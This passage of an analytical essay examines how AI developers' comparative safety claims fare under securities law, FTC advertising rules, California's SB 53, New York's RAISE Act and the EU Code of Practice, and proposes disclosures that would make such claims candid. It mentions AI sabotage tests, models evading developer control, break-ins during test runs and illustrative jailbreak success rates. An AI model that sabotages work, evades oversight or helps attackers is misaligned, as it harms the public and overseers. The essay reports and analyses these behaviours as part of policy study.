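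The Court also said that an opinion is not misleading just because the company knows of some fact that points the other way (reproduced in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2015). Reasonable investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion, and they read it in the context of the whole document. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* explains that, to win, investors who sue have to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made the opinion misleading.

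Suppose a developer writes in a registration statement, "We believe this is our safest model yet." How a court would rule probably depends on what the developer left out:

| What the developer left out | Is the statement misleading? |
|---|---|
| It never ran its earlier models on the same tests | Probably, because investors would assume that it had compared them |
| Its own staff rated the overall risk as higher than before | Probably, because "safest" suggests the opposite |
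| The model did slightly worse on one of 40 measures | Probably not |
| Nobody knows how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe | Unclear |

The last row is the hardest case because the developer claimed only a ranking. The developer could argue that investors know how uncertain these risks are, especially if the same document warns about them.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put "best-aligned" two sentences away from its warning about alignment-related risk, so a court would have trouble calling the claim a half-truth. A filing that quoted only the "best-aligned" sentence would be much easier to challenge. So would one that quoted OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" without saying that the trial could detect only very large effects, because that limit is a fact about the inquiry behind the opinion.

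Securities law has two serious limits here. It protects people as investors, so an omission counts only if it would matter to someone buying or selling shares. A small chance of an epidemic may have little effect on the share price even if it matters enormously to the public. Courts also often dismiss vague praise as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. A developer could use that defence if it doesn't say which tests "safest" refers to.

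### The overall impression on consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive advertising. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It judges the overall impression, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Accurate fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, so a developer can't count on a caveat on page 90 of a system card to make up for a misleading launch post.

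The FTC has long encouraged advertisers to name the competitors they compare themselves with, provided the comparison is clear. Its most useful examples come from the Green Guides, its guidance on environmental advertising:

- A package carries the label "50% more recycled content than before" after its maker raised the recycled content from 2% to 3%. The FTC considers this technically true but likely to suggest, wrongly, that the maker now uses significantly more recycled material.
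- A company advertises bathroom tiles with "20% more recycled content". This could mean more than its previous tiles or more than its competitors' tiles. The company needs evidence for both meanings, or has to say which one it intends.
- A company says that its diaper liner has "the most recycled content". According to the FTC, this suggests that the liner contains a significant amount of recycled material and significantly more than its rivals. If either is false, the claim is deceptive even though the liner really does rank first.

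The tile example applies directly to "a safer assistant", which is ambiguous in the same way. If the FTC treated "the safest model" as it treats the claim in the diaper liner example, a developer would have to show that its model was quite safe and clearly safer than the others. That is far more than "safest" literally means, but it is probably close to what many customers would understand.

The Green Guides are not binding and cover only environmental claims, so the FTC would have to make this argument anew for AI. The argument would have some support from another FTC rule, which requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim, even an implied one, before they make it. If "safest yet" implies "safe enough to run your email", the developer needs evidence that the model is safe enough to do that.

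In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI weapons scanners for the entrances to schools and other buildings. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers about how well the scanners worked, including in comparison with ordinary metal detectors. Customers could check those claims because they could see when the scanners missed knives or flagged lunchboxes. The case does not settle how the FTC would treat a claim that one AI model is less likely than another to cause a disaster, which nobody can check in that way.

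### Tesla and the five-star cars

In 2018 Tesla got into a dispute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which crash-tests new cars and rates their safety with up to five stars. Tesla's Model 3 had received five stars in every category. In October, Tesla said in a blog post that NHTSA's data showed the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had ever tested.

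The agency replied that it doesn't distinguish between cars beyond the five-star rating, so no five-star car is the "safest". Its chief counsel then wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, telling the company to stop making such claims and saying that the agency was referring the matter to the FTC.

One of NHTSA's objections was that frontal crash test results can be compared only between cars of similar weight. The test drives a car into a fixed barrier, which resembles a collision with another car of about the same weight. In a collision with a heavy pickup truck, the occupants of a lighter car may be worse off even if their car had the better test score.

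Tesla answered that its statements were accurate and gave consumers objective information for comparing five-star cars. It was partly right, because a single top rating can hide differences that buyers care about. But "any car ever tested" included much heavier vehicles, and the frontal test could not support a comparison with them.

AI developers can make the same mistake when they turn test results into a ranking. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both warned against reading the scores too precisely, but a marketing department can still quote a score without the warning. NHTSA was well placed to object because it had run the tests and had guidelines on how carmakers could advertise the results. Developers run the tests behind many AI safety comparisons, so often no public agency is in a position to object in the same way.

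### "Reduced risk" tobacco

American tobacco law requires companies to get permission before they claim that one product is safer than another. The rule followed decades of experience with "light" cigarettes, which delivered less tar in machine tests. Smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, so those who switched got little or no health benefit.

Since 2009 a company has needed an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can market a tobacco product as less harmful than others. To claim lower risk, it has to show that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces harm to individual users and benefits the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. The population requirement accounts for how many people use the product. A product that halves the risk per user would leave total harm unchanged if every smoker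 switched to it and an equal number of people who would otherwise have avoided tobacco started using it.

The advertising must also help people understand what the lower risk means for their overall health. The FDA can require the company to name the comparison product and state the size of the difference right next to the most prominent claim.

In October 2019 the FDA allowed Swedish Match to advertise that using General Snus, its smokeless tobacco, instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases, including lung cancer. The claim names both the baseline and the harms. The company had applied in 2014, so smokers who might have benefited from switching couldn't read the claim in its advertising for five years. A similar delay would make advance permission hard to apply to AI, because developers often replace a model within months. But two of the tobacco requirements, testing the product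 as people use it and counting the people it newly exposes to risk, don't depend on slow approval.

### What California's SB 53 bans

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

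The ban could apply to a launch post or an interview, because it isn't limited to official reports or to statements aimed at investors or customers. But it concerns "statements", so if courts read it as the Supreme Court read Rule 10b-5(b), it will cover half-truths but not silence.

A catastrophic risk, for this purpose, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

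- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A vague safety claim is harder to challenge under law or advertising rules than a precise one, although it can mislead people more. A developer that calls a model its "safest yet" could argue that it meant flattery, prompt injection or some other everyday problem, not catastrophes. This defence would be weaker if the claim appeared beside a discussion of biological weapons.

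The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone isn't enough. A developer that ran sensible tests and reached the wrong conclusion would probably be protected. The outcome is less clear when a comparison is true but misleads readers. In the negotiation experiments described earlier, people who misled others with true statements rated themselves as fairly honest, and a developer might sincerely believe the same about its launch post. The dispute would then be about whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen how readers would take the claim.

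Legislators added this exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The new maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, and far less for the largest developers. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The ban covers all frontier developers, but the penalty section names only large ones, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that misleads the public.

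A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is a real danger, because companies could stop giving warnings as well as reassurances. The law partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, whenever they release a new frontier model, but they can still stay silent elsewhere. Silence is probably better than a misleading comparison, but a frank account would be better than either.

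### A web-search baseline written into law

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes, among other things, risk from information a model provides if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). This exclusion is a legal version of the argument that "it's already on Google", but it is narrower than the version developers often use.

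The exclusion covers information, but a model may be dangerous because it helps people use that information. If a novice describes a failed experiment and a chatbot works out what went wrong, there may be no web page with a similar answer. If a model combines facts from 30 papers into one plan, each fact is public, but the plan probably isn't public "in a substantially similar form".

The exclusion also requires a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't invoke it by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer. California has therefore rejected the post-AI baseline here. Under the law, a model is also a source of catastrophic risk if it would "materially contribute" to the harm. This test is easier to meet than Meta's test for a "critical" model, because two interchangeable models could both contribute materially.

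But the baseline has no fixed date, so it can still change over time. If someone copies a model's dangerous answers onto an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote it. Anthropic's comparison with the tools of 2023 doesn't have this problem.

The exclusion also affects the ban on misleading statements. A developer's false claim that its model's dangerous answers are all available elsewhere may be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But if the claim is true, the risk from those answers isn't legally "catastrophic", even if the information could help kill many people. A developer could then truthfully say its model adds nothing to what is already available and leave readers believing the danger is small.

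### New York's RAISE Act

New York will have nearly the same ban from January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original RAISE Act with a text that closely follows SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, its exclusion for public information and its good-faith exception.

An earlier version, as the National Law Review describes it, barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents they produced under the law. The final text no longer mentions omissions, which makes it harder to use against a developer that leaves information out. But it covers statements outside those documents, and it no longer requires proof that the developer knew a statement was misleading. This is probably an improvement for comparative claims, because people mostly see them in launch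 posts and news stories.

New York's penalties are slightly higher than California's. The text on the State Senate's website allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers. The law doesn't give members of the public a right to sue.

As of October 2026, California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has been in force for nine months and New York's has not yet taken effect, so courts have had little time to decide what counts as misleading.

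### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code

In Europe, a developer can use a comparison to reduce its duties. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the work on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter normally requires independent outside testing of the most advanced models. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", the developer can skip this testing and doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. A favourable comparison can therefore leave the public with less information about the model's level of risk.

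The developer must establish this separately for each major type of risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control:

1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including in their behaviour or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

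The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in its measurements. This meaning of "safer" is much stricter than the one in most launch posts. Mythos Preview would have had great difficulty qualifying as safer than Opus 4.6, because its better alignment came with much greater capabilities.

Developers can use the rule most easily for smaller models in the same family. *The EU Code of Practice*, a published talk, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that the largest model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar protections, it may not need to repeat all the work for them. That seems sensible, and Anthropic used the same reasoning when it judged Sonnet 5.5 by comparison with Opus 5.5.

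Comparisons with competitors will rarely qualify, because the developer needs enough information about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and it usually can't get this for a rival's closed model. The Code assumes that a developer has this information for its own models.

The reference model is the weak point. Normally it must have gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. But a model already on the market when the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new model with one that never had such an assessment, much as a chain of comparisons between medical devices can lead back to a product with little evidence behind it.

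If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This addresses a problem seen with Opus 5, where a comparison stayed the same while the estimate for the baseline model got worse. But six months is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

### Which comparisons the rules reach

| Rule | Comparisons it can reach | Comparisons that escape |
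|---|---|---|
| US securities law | All three kinds, if they mislead investors about something that matters to them | Those that mislead only the public |
| FTC rules | "Safest yet" and "safer than competitors" in advertising, and web-search claims if a developer uses them to sell a product | Those outside marketing, such as answers to a legislator |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | "Safest yet" and "safer than competitors" when they are about catastrophic risk, and false claims that dangerous information is already public | Those about everyday harms, true claims about public information, and reasonable claims in good faith |
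| EU Code | Comparisons with a reference model, usually the developer's own, that a developer uses to reduce its duties | Advertising, which the Code doesn't regulate |

"Safer than competitors" is probably the easiest of the three claims to challenge. It influences what customers buy, the FTC has guidance on such claims, and American law lets competitors sue over false or misleading advertising. A rival also has the money and technical knowledge to show that a test was unfair. Rivals have less reason to object to "safest model yet", and the developer holds most of the evidence about its earlier models.

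Of the three claims, a true claim of "no more uplift than web search" is the most likely to fall outside these rules. Customers rarely choose a chatbot because of it, and SB 53 excludes risk from publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk.

All these rules work less well when nobody knows the level of risk. It is hard to prove that "safest yet" gave readers a false impression of the danger without a reliable estimate of that danger. The FTC's reasonable-basis requirement is the most promising way around this, because the developer needs evidence for what it implies and the FTC doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. However, the requirement applies only to advertising, and the FTC would first have to establish that "safest yet" implies anything about how safe the model is in absolute terms.

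## What a candid developer must state alongside a comparison

A developer can follow all of these rules and still leave readers unable to judge how dangerous its model is. To prevent that, it would have to publish seven facts alongside the comparison:

1. what it compared the model with, and when
2. an estimate or range for the absolute risk, or a plain statement that it can't give one
3. how much more the new model can do, and how much more people will use it
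4. which measures got worse
5. how uncertain the results are
6. how much the total risk has changed since a fixed date
7. who did the measuring, and who paid for it

Medical researchers already report most of these. Many journals ask them to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. CONSORT recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect for any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a heart attack. The checklist also includes the dates of the trial, a measure of uncertainty, the harms in each group and the source of funding.

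The FDA's 2023 guidance on advertising prescription drugs to consumers similarly recommends that drug companies give absolute figures alongside any relative one. An ad claiming that a drug "halves the risk of a stroke" would add, for example, "from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100". The guidance isn't binding, and the studies described earlier found that the relative figure still sways people who see both.

The closest equivalent for AI is STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which researchers wrote after consulting 23 experts. A developer that follows it explains how a test relates to a real threat, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, and how people scored on the same questions. That covers the baseline and much of the uncertainty. But STREAM covers only capability, so a developer could follow it fully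 without saying how likely an attack is or how many people will use the model.

### Why readers need each fact

A developer needs to specify which AI systems its baseline includes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a baseline "with current AI systems" might include the company's own models or only its competitors'. If it includes the company's own, the company reports only the risk its newest model adds and never has to account for the risk its earlier models added.

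The date of a comparison matters because models change quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, so it left out Opus 5, which was already on the market when the report appeared. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Counts need the same details. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, complained that the company hadn't fully answered which period, models and kinds of test the number covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. (They weren't. There was a fourth.)

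Koessler and colleagues want companies to state in absolute terms how much AI adds to an existing danger. They observe that a 5% increase in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths. Sharks kill perhaps ten people a year worldwide, so 5% more is less than one death, while for heart attacks it is many thousands.

Even careful writers can be ambiguous about whether a percentage increase is absolute or relative. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company accepting "a 0.01% increase" in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risk was 1 in 1,000, an increase of 0.01 percentage points adds 1 in 10,000, but an increase of 0.01% of the original risk adds only 1 in 10 million.

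A developer can describe a change in capability without test scores, in words that most readers will understand better than a benchmark score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview in nearly the same words, except that the tasks would take "hours or days".

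Anthropic described exposure in words too, but numbers would be better there. A developer that wants to keep its usage figures secret can publish the ratio of the new model's usage to the previous model's, which is enough to show whether growth in use will outweigh a lower failure rate.

MARIA, Chen and colleagues' framework for replacing existing processes with AI systems, has a useful rule for handling measures that got worse. One system dominates another only if it does no worse on any of the chosen measures and better on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators should call the systems incomparable and say what further tests might settle the comparison. Mythos Preview wouldn't count as safer than Opus 4.6 under this rule, because it did worse in a sabotage test. The rule is probably too strict for a launch post, but a developer that calls a mixed result "safer" can at least state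 the exceptions alongside the claim.

Besides giving a confidence interval, a developer should say which harms its evidence covers less well, so that readers know where to expect surprises. In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to act reliably and secretly for a long time, but less about harms that a single action could cause. The break-ins of summer 2026 seem closer to the second kind.

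Reporting the total change since a fixed date keeps a series of small steps from hiding a large change. In the earlier example, ten releases led to a sixfold rise that no single developer had to report.

It also matters who made the measurement. In February Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research and development (R&D) as "very low" in its risk report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that section and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the rating. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the rating rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 Anthropic staff. They know the models well and may be right, but readers who assumed the rating came from a laboratory test would want to know about the survey.

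The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the draft of the August report for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions, which took 24 minutes. The review began by disclosing that a Claude model had written it. That disclosure is useful, but a check by the developer's own model does not replace an outside review. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review, but Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not used it for this report.

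### What "very low" commits a developer to

Anthropic's February report covered four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated R&D | "Very low" |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

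The ratings come without numbers, so it is unclear what would have to happen for one of them to be wrong. We would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the yearly chance of one were 1 in a million or 1 in 20.

Some fields give terms like "very low" fixed meanings. In European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. Two readers who applied these two definitions to "very low" could differ by a factor of a thousand without realizing it.

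If a developer gives a number for a risk instead of only calling it low, readers can also apply their own standards rather than trusting the developer's. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits on accidents that could kill 1,000 people. A yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, but unacceptable under a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels.

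Risk levels stated only in words, such as "very low" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", also can't be added together. American regulators could combine their limits on three dangers from rocket launches because the limits were numbers. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to 3 × 30.

The word "absolute" can also confuse readers. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like its own. This estimate is useful but hypothetical, since other developers may be more or less careful. In April Anthropic wrote that "very low, but higher than for previous models" described both this industry-wide risk and the risk that its own models added. If ten such developers each added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the industry's total would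 be about 1 in 1,000, so "very low" would have to cover at least a tenfold range.

In February Anthropic wrote that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", which implies a ceiling on the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits are worth $100 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The company's work would then fail the test if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were above 1%. A developer confident enough to say it passes such a test could publish the ceiling, even if it can't say how far below the ceiling the risk is.

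A change in the rating also shows whether the developer's estimate of risk rose or fell, but not by how much. Readers of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) could see that Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk had gone up in August, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold. They could have judged the size of the increase from a one-line scale such as "very low: below 1 in 10,000 a year; low: from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" (again, the figures are illustrative).

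### Can anyone put a number on an unprecedented harm?

Critics would say that the numbers on such a scale are guesses that look precise, and Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. Few incidents have happened, so estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgment. Researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Williams and colleagues cite similar difficulties in defending comparisons.

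Chen and colleagues go further and recommend measuring only the difference between two systems. In their example, two people score each application an organisation receives, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than a point. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two scorers with an AI system. Nobody knows what the correct scores would have been, so the organisation compares the new arrangement with the old.

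Chen and colleagues openly assume that the risk of the existing system is tolerable. That assumption makes sense for an organisation that has worked with human reviewers for years and accepts their mistakes. But for catastrophic risks from AI, people disagree about whether the existing risk is tolerable.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish several reasons why the right answer may be missing. It may be unknowable, such as what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. It may arrive late or cost too much to find. Or an organisation could easily collect or disclose the information but chooses not to. A developer that says it can't estimate a risk should make clear how much of the missing information it is choosing not to collect or disclose, since it already has usage figures and incident counts.

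In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer take nearly the opposite view from Chen and colleagues. They argue that a developer should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and then update it. They wrote in their own names for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They reviewed five AI developers' safety frameworks and found that none provided for estimating probabilities or stated how much remaining risk the developer would accept.

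Collman and colleagues suspect that developers avoid these estimates because honest ones would look unacceptable. They may be right, but the difficulty of estimating would explain the silence just as well. Their demand doesn't depend on the motive, because outsiders can criticise executives' guesses and the reasoning behind them only if they are published.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how one might build such an estimate. They split the yearly harm from a type of attack into four factors, which experts estimate first without AI and then with it. The experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and combines them, which produces a range for the total. With illustrative figures for a kind of cyberattack:

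| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $28.8 million |

Suppose each of the four estimates with the model could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 9 (3 to the power of √4). The range is then roughly $3 million to $260 million. That is very wide, but an insurer or a legislator can still conclude from it that damage in the billions is unlikely.

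If the experts are all too optimistic, their errors multiply instead. Four estimates that are each three times too low make the total 81 times too low, so the true damage would be about $2.3 billion. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will deliberately aim for low totals, and suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack. That makes it harder for any one person to skew the result, but it won't help if all the assessors are too optimistic.

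Murray and colleagues' best argument for numbers is that people can check them. If a developer predicts that damage from a type of attack will rise tenfold, anyone can compare the prediction with next year's losses. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. They began with cyberattacks, where AI is already increasing the risk, and admit that there is still little data for testing their models. For biological weapons attacks, the lack of recent cases provides only an upper limit on how often they happen.

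Whether a developer can publish a numerical estimate depends on the risk. For cybercrime, a developer with millions of users should be able to publish a range. For a model escaping human control, where there are no past cases to count, "we can't give a reliable estimate" may be the most honest statement. But a developer that writes this shouldn't also call the risk "very low" without explaining what it means by that. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them. That seems right for now, and it means a developer can publish an uncertain estimate without anyone having to rely on it alone.

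### Attackers, short announcements and the price of candour

Some details would help attackers, such as the wording that gets past a developer's filters. But an attacker gains very little from the date of a baseline, a range for the yearly risk or the name of a testing company. Disclosure is harder when a model has a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet. The developer can then say publicly that a measure got worse, give a regulator the details, and publish them after fixing the weakness.

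In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted text that would make misuse easier or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Several footnotes cite intellectual property, and concern about attackers can't justify those redactions. Anthropic lets technical employees read the redacted text, promises to show it to some external reviewers, and asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. GovAI reports that an independent third party will also review a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and if Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". It would be better if someone other than Anthropic decided what counts as significant.

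Caveats can fit even in a short launch announcement. "Very low, but higher than for previous models" is eight words long and gives a level, though a vague one, and a direction. "Fewer reckless actions than our last model" is only three words longer than "our safest model yet" and is a much narrower claim. If there is no room for the caveat, the developer can leave out the comparison.

The complaint that companies suffer for being frank is harder to answer. In response to Anthropic's August report, the Next Web ran the headline "Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off", and Axios ran one saying that the company "sees AI risks rising". A developer that published no such report would have avoided both headlines.

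Some readers do reward candour. Mowshowitz found parts of the report alarming but thought slightly better of Anthropic afterwards, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. But most people will see only the headline. If every developer had to publish the same facts, a frank one would no longer stand out for its bad news. The complaint therefore supports a common requirement but does little to justify staying vague.

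### What belongs in a headline, a system card and a report to a regulator

Readers of a launch post need less detail than readers of a system card, and a regulator needs more than either:

| Fact | Launch post | System card | Regulator or outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Its name and date | Versions, settings and safeguards of every model compared | Enough access to repeat the comparison |
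| Absolute risk | A range, or "we can't estimate this" | The reasoning behind it | The full calculation, including estimates that staff disputed |
| Capability and exposure | Whether either has grown | By how much, at least as a ratio | Actual usage figures |
| Measures that got worse | The most serious one | All of them | The underlying records |
| Uncertainty | Whether the difference could be chance | Sample sizes, ranges and known weaknesses of the tests | Weaknesses too dangerous to publish |
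| Total since a fixed date | One figure, if there is one | Figures for each year | Data that a regulator can combine with other developers' |
| Who measured | "Our own tests", or the tester's name | Who paid, and whether the tester could publish freely | Contracts and unpublished reviews |

The launch post should state anything that would change the conclusion of someone who reads only the post, even if the linked system card also covers it. Usually this means the worst regression and the level of risk, or the fact that nobody knows that level.

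The system card should include enough evidence for a sceptical specialist to reconstruct the claim. The simplest test is whether a reader could use the same evidence to reach a different overall conclusion, for instance by giving more weight to a measure that got worse.

Unlike a developer, a regulator can combine the developer's figures with intelligence about how many people are trying to carry out attacks, and can add up the risks from several developers. Both require raw numbers, which the developer may have good reasons not to publish. Outside reviewers sometimes get access to unpublished material already. METR (2026) writes that Anthropic gave it such material for its review of the February report. METR later updated the review and published both versions with an account of the changes.

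### Three claims rewritten

The model in these examples, Heron 3, doesn't exist, and all the figures are illustrative.

A launch post might say, "Heron 3 is our safest model yet." A candid version would be:

> In our own tests in September 2026, Heron 3 took a destructive shortcut in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 1.1% for Heron 2, but it helped with misuse more often (6% of requests, up from 4%). We expect people to give it about five times as many tasks, so the total number of destructive shortcuts will probably rise. We can't reliably estimate the chance that Heron 3 will contribute to a catastrophe.

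The two shortcut rates let customers check the developer's claim. The misuse figure shows that "safest" depended on a judgment about which failures matter most, and a parent or a police officer might judge differently. If the model did five times as many tasks, it would take about 1.8 times as many shortcuts (5 × 0.4/1.1), which few people would guess from "safest model yet". The last sentence stops readers from treating an improvement on everyday tasks as evidence about catastrophes.

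For "Heron 3 is safer than competing models", the developer could write:

> In September 2026 a testing company we paid tried to trick Heron 3 and two competing models into helping with cyberattacks, in 200 conversations with each. It succeeded 18 times with Heron 3, 26 times with the second-best model and 41 times with the third. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. A determined attacker could probably get help from any of them.

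Readers now know that the claim concerns one kind of misuse and two competitors, and that the top-ranked model fails 9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would have about a 76% chance of getting help. The model leads the second-best by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 10, so a business choosing between the two could reasonably decide on price. Because the developer paid the testers, a cautious buyer may want to see whether anyone else got the same result.

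The claim that "Heron 3 gives no more help with biological weapons than a web search" could become:

> In spring 2026 we gave 200 novices a practice task in a laboratory. Half had web search, and half had web search plus Heron 3 with its filters off. Six people in each group finished, but the trial was too small to rule out that the model tripled their chances of finishing or cut them to a third. We don't know how likely an attack is with web search alone, so this result doesn't show that the danger is low.

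If the developer also blocked AI-written search results, it should say so in the system card, because the baseline would then be close to the tools of 2023 and the developer could reuse it for its next model. "Filters off" means the result is about the model itself, so it would still apply if someone stole the model or got around the filters. The last sentence separates what the model adds from how dangerous the world already is. The developer would probably be most reluctant to print the word "tripled", but without it, a reader would take six against six as proof that the model made no difference.
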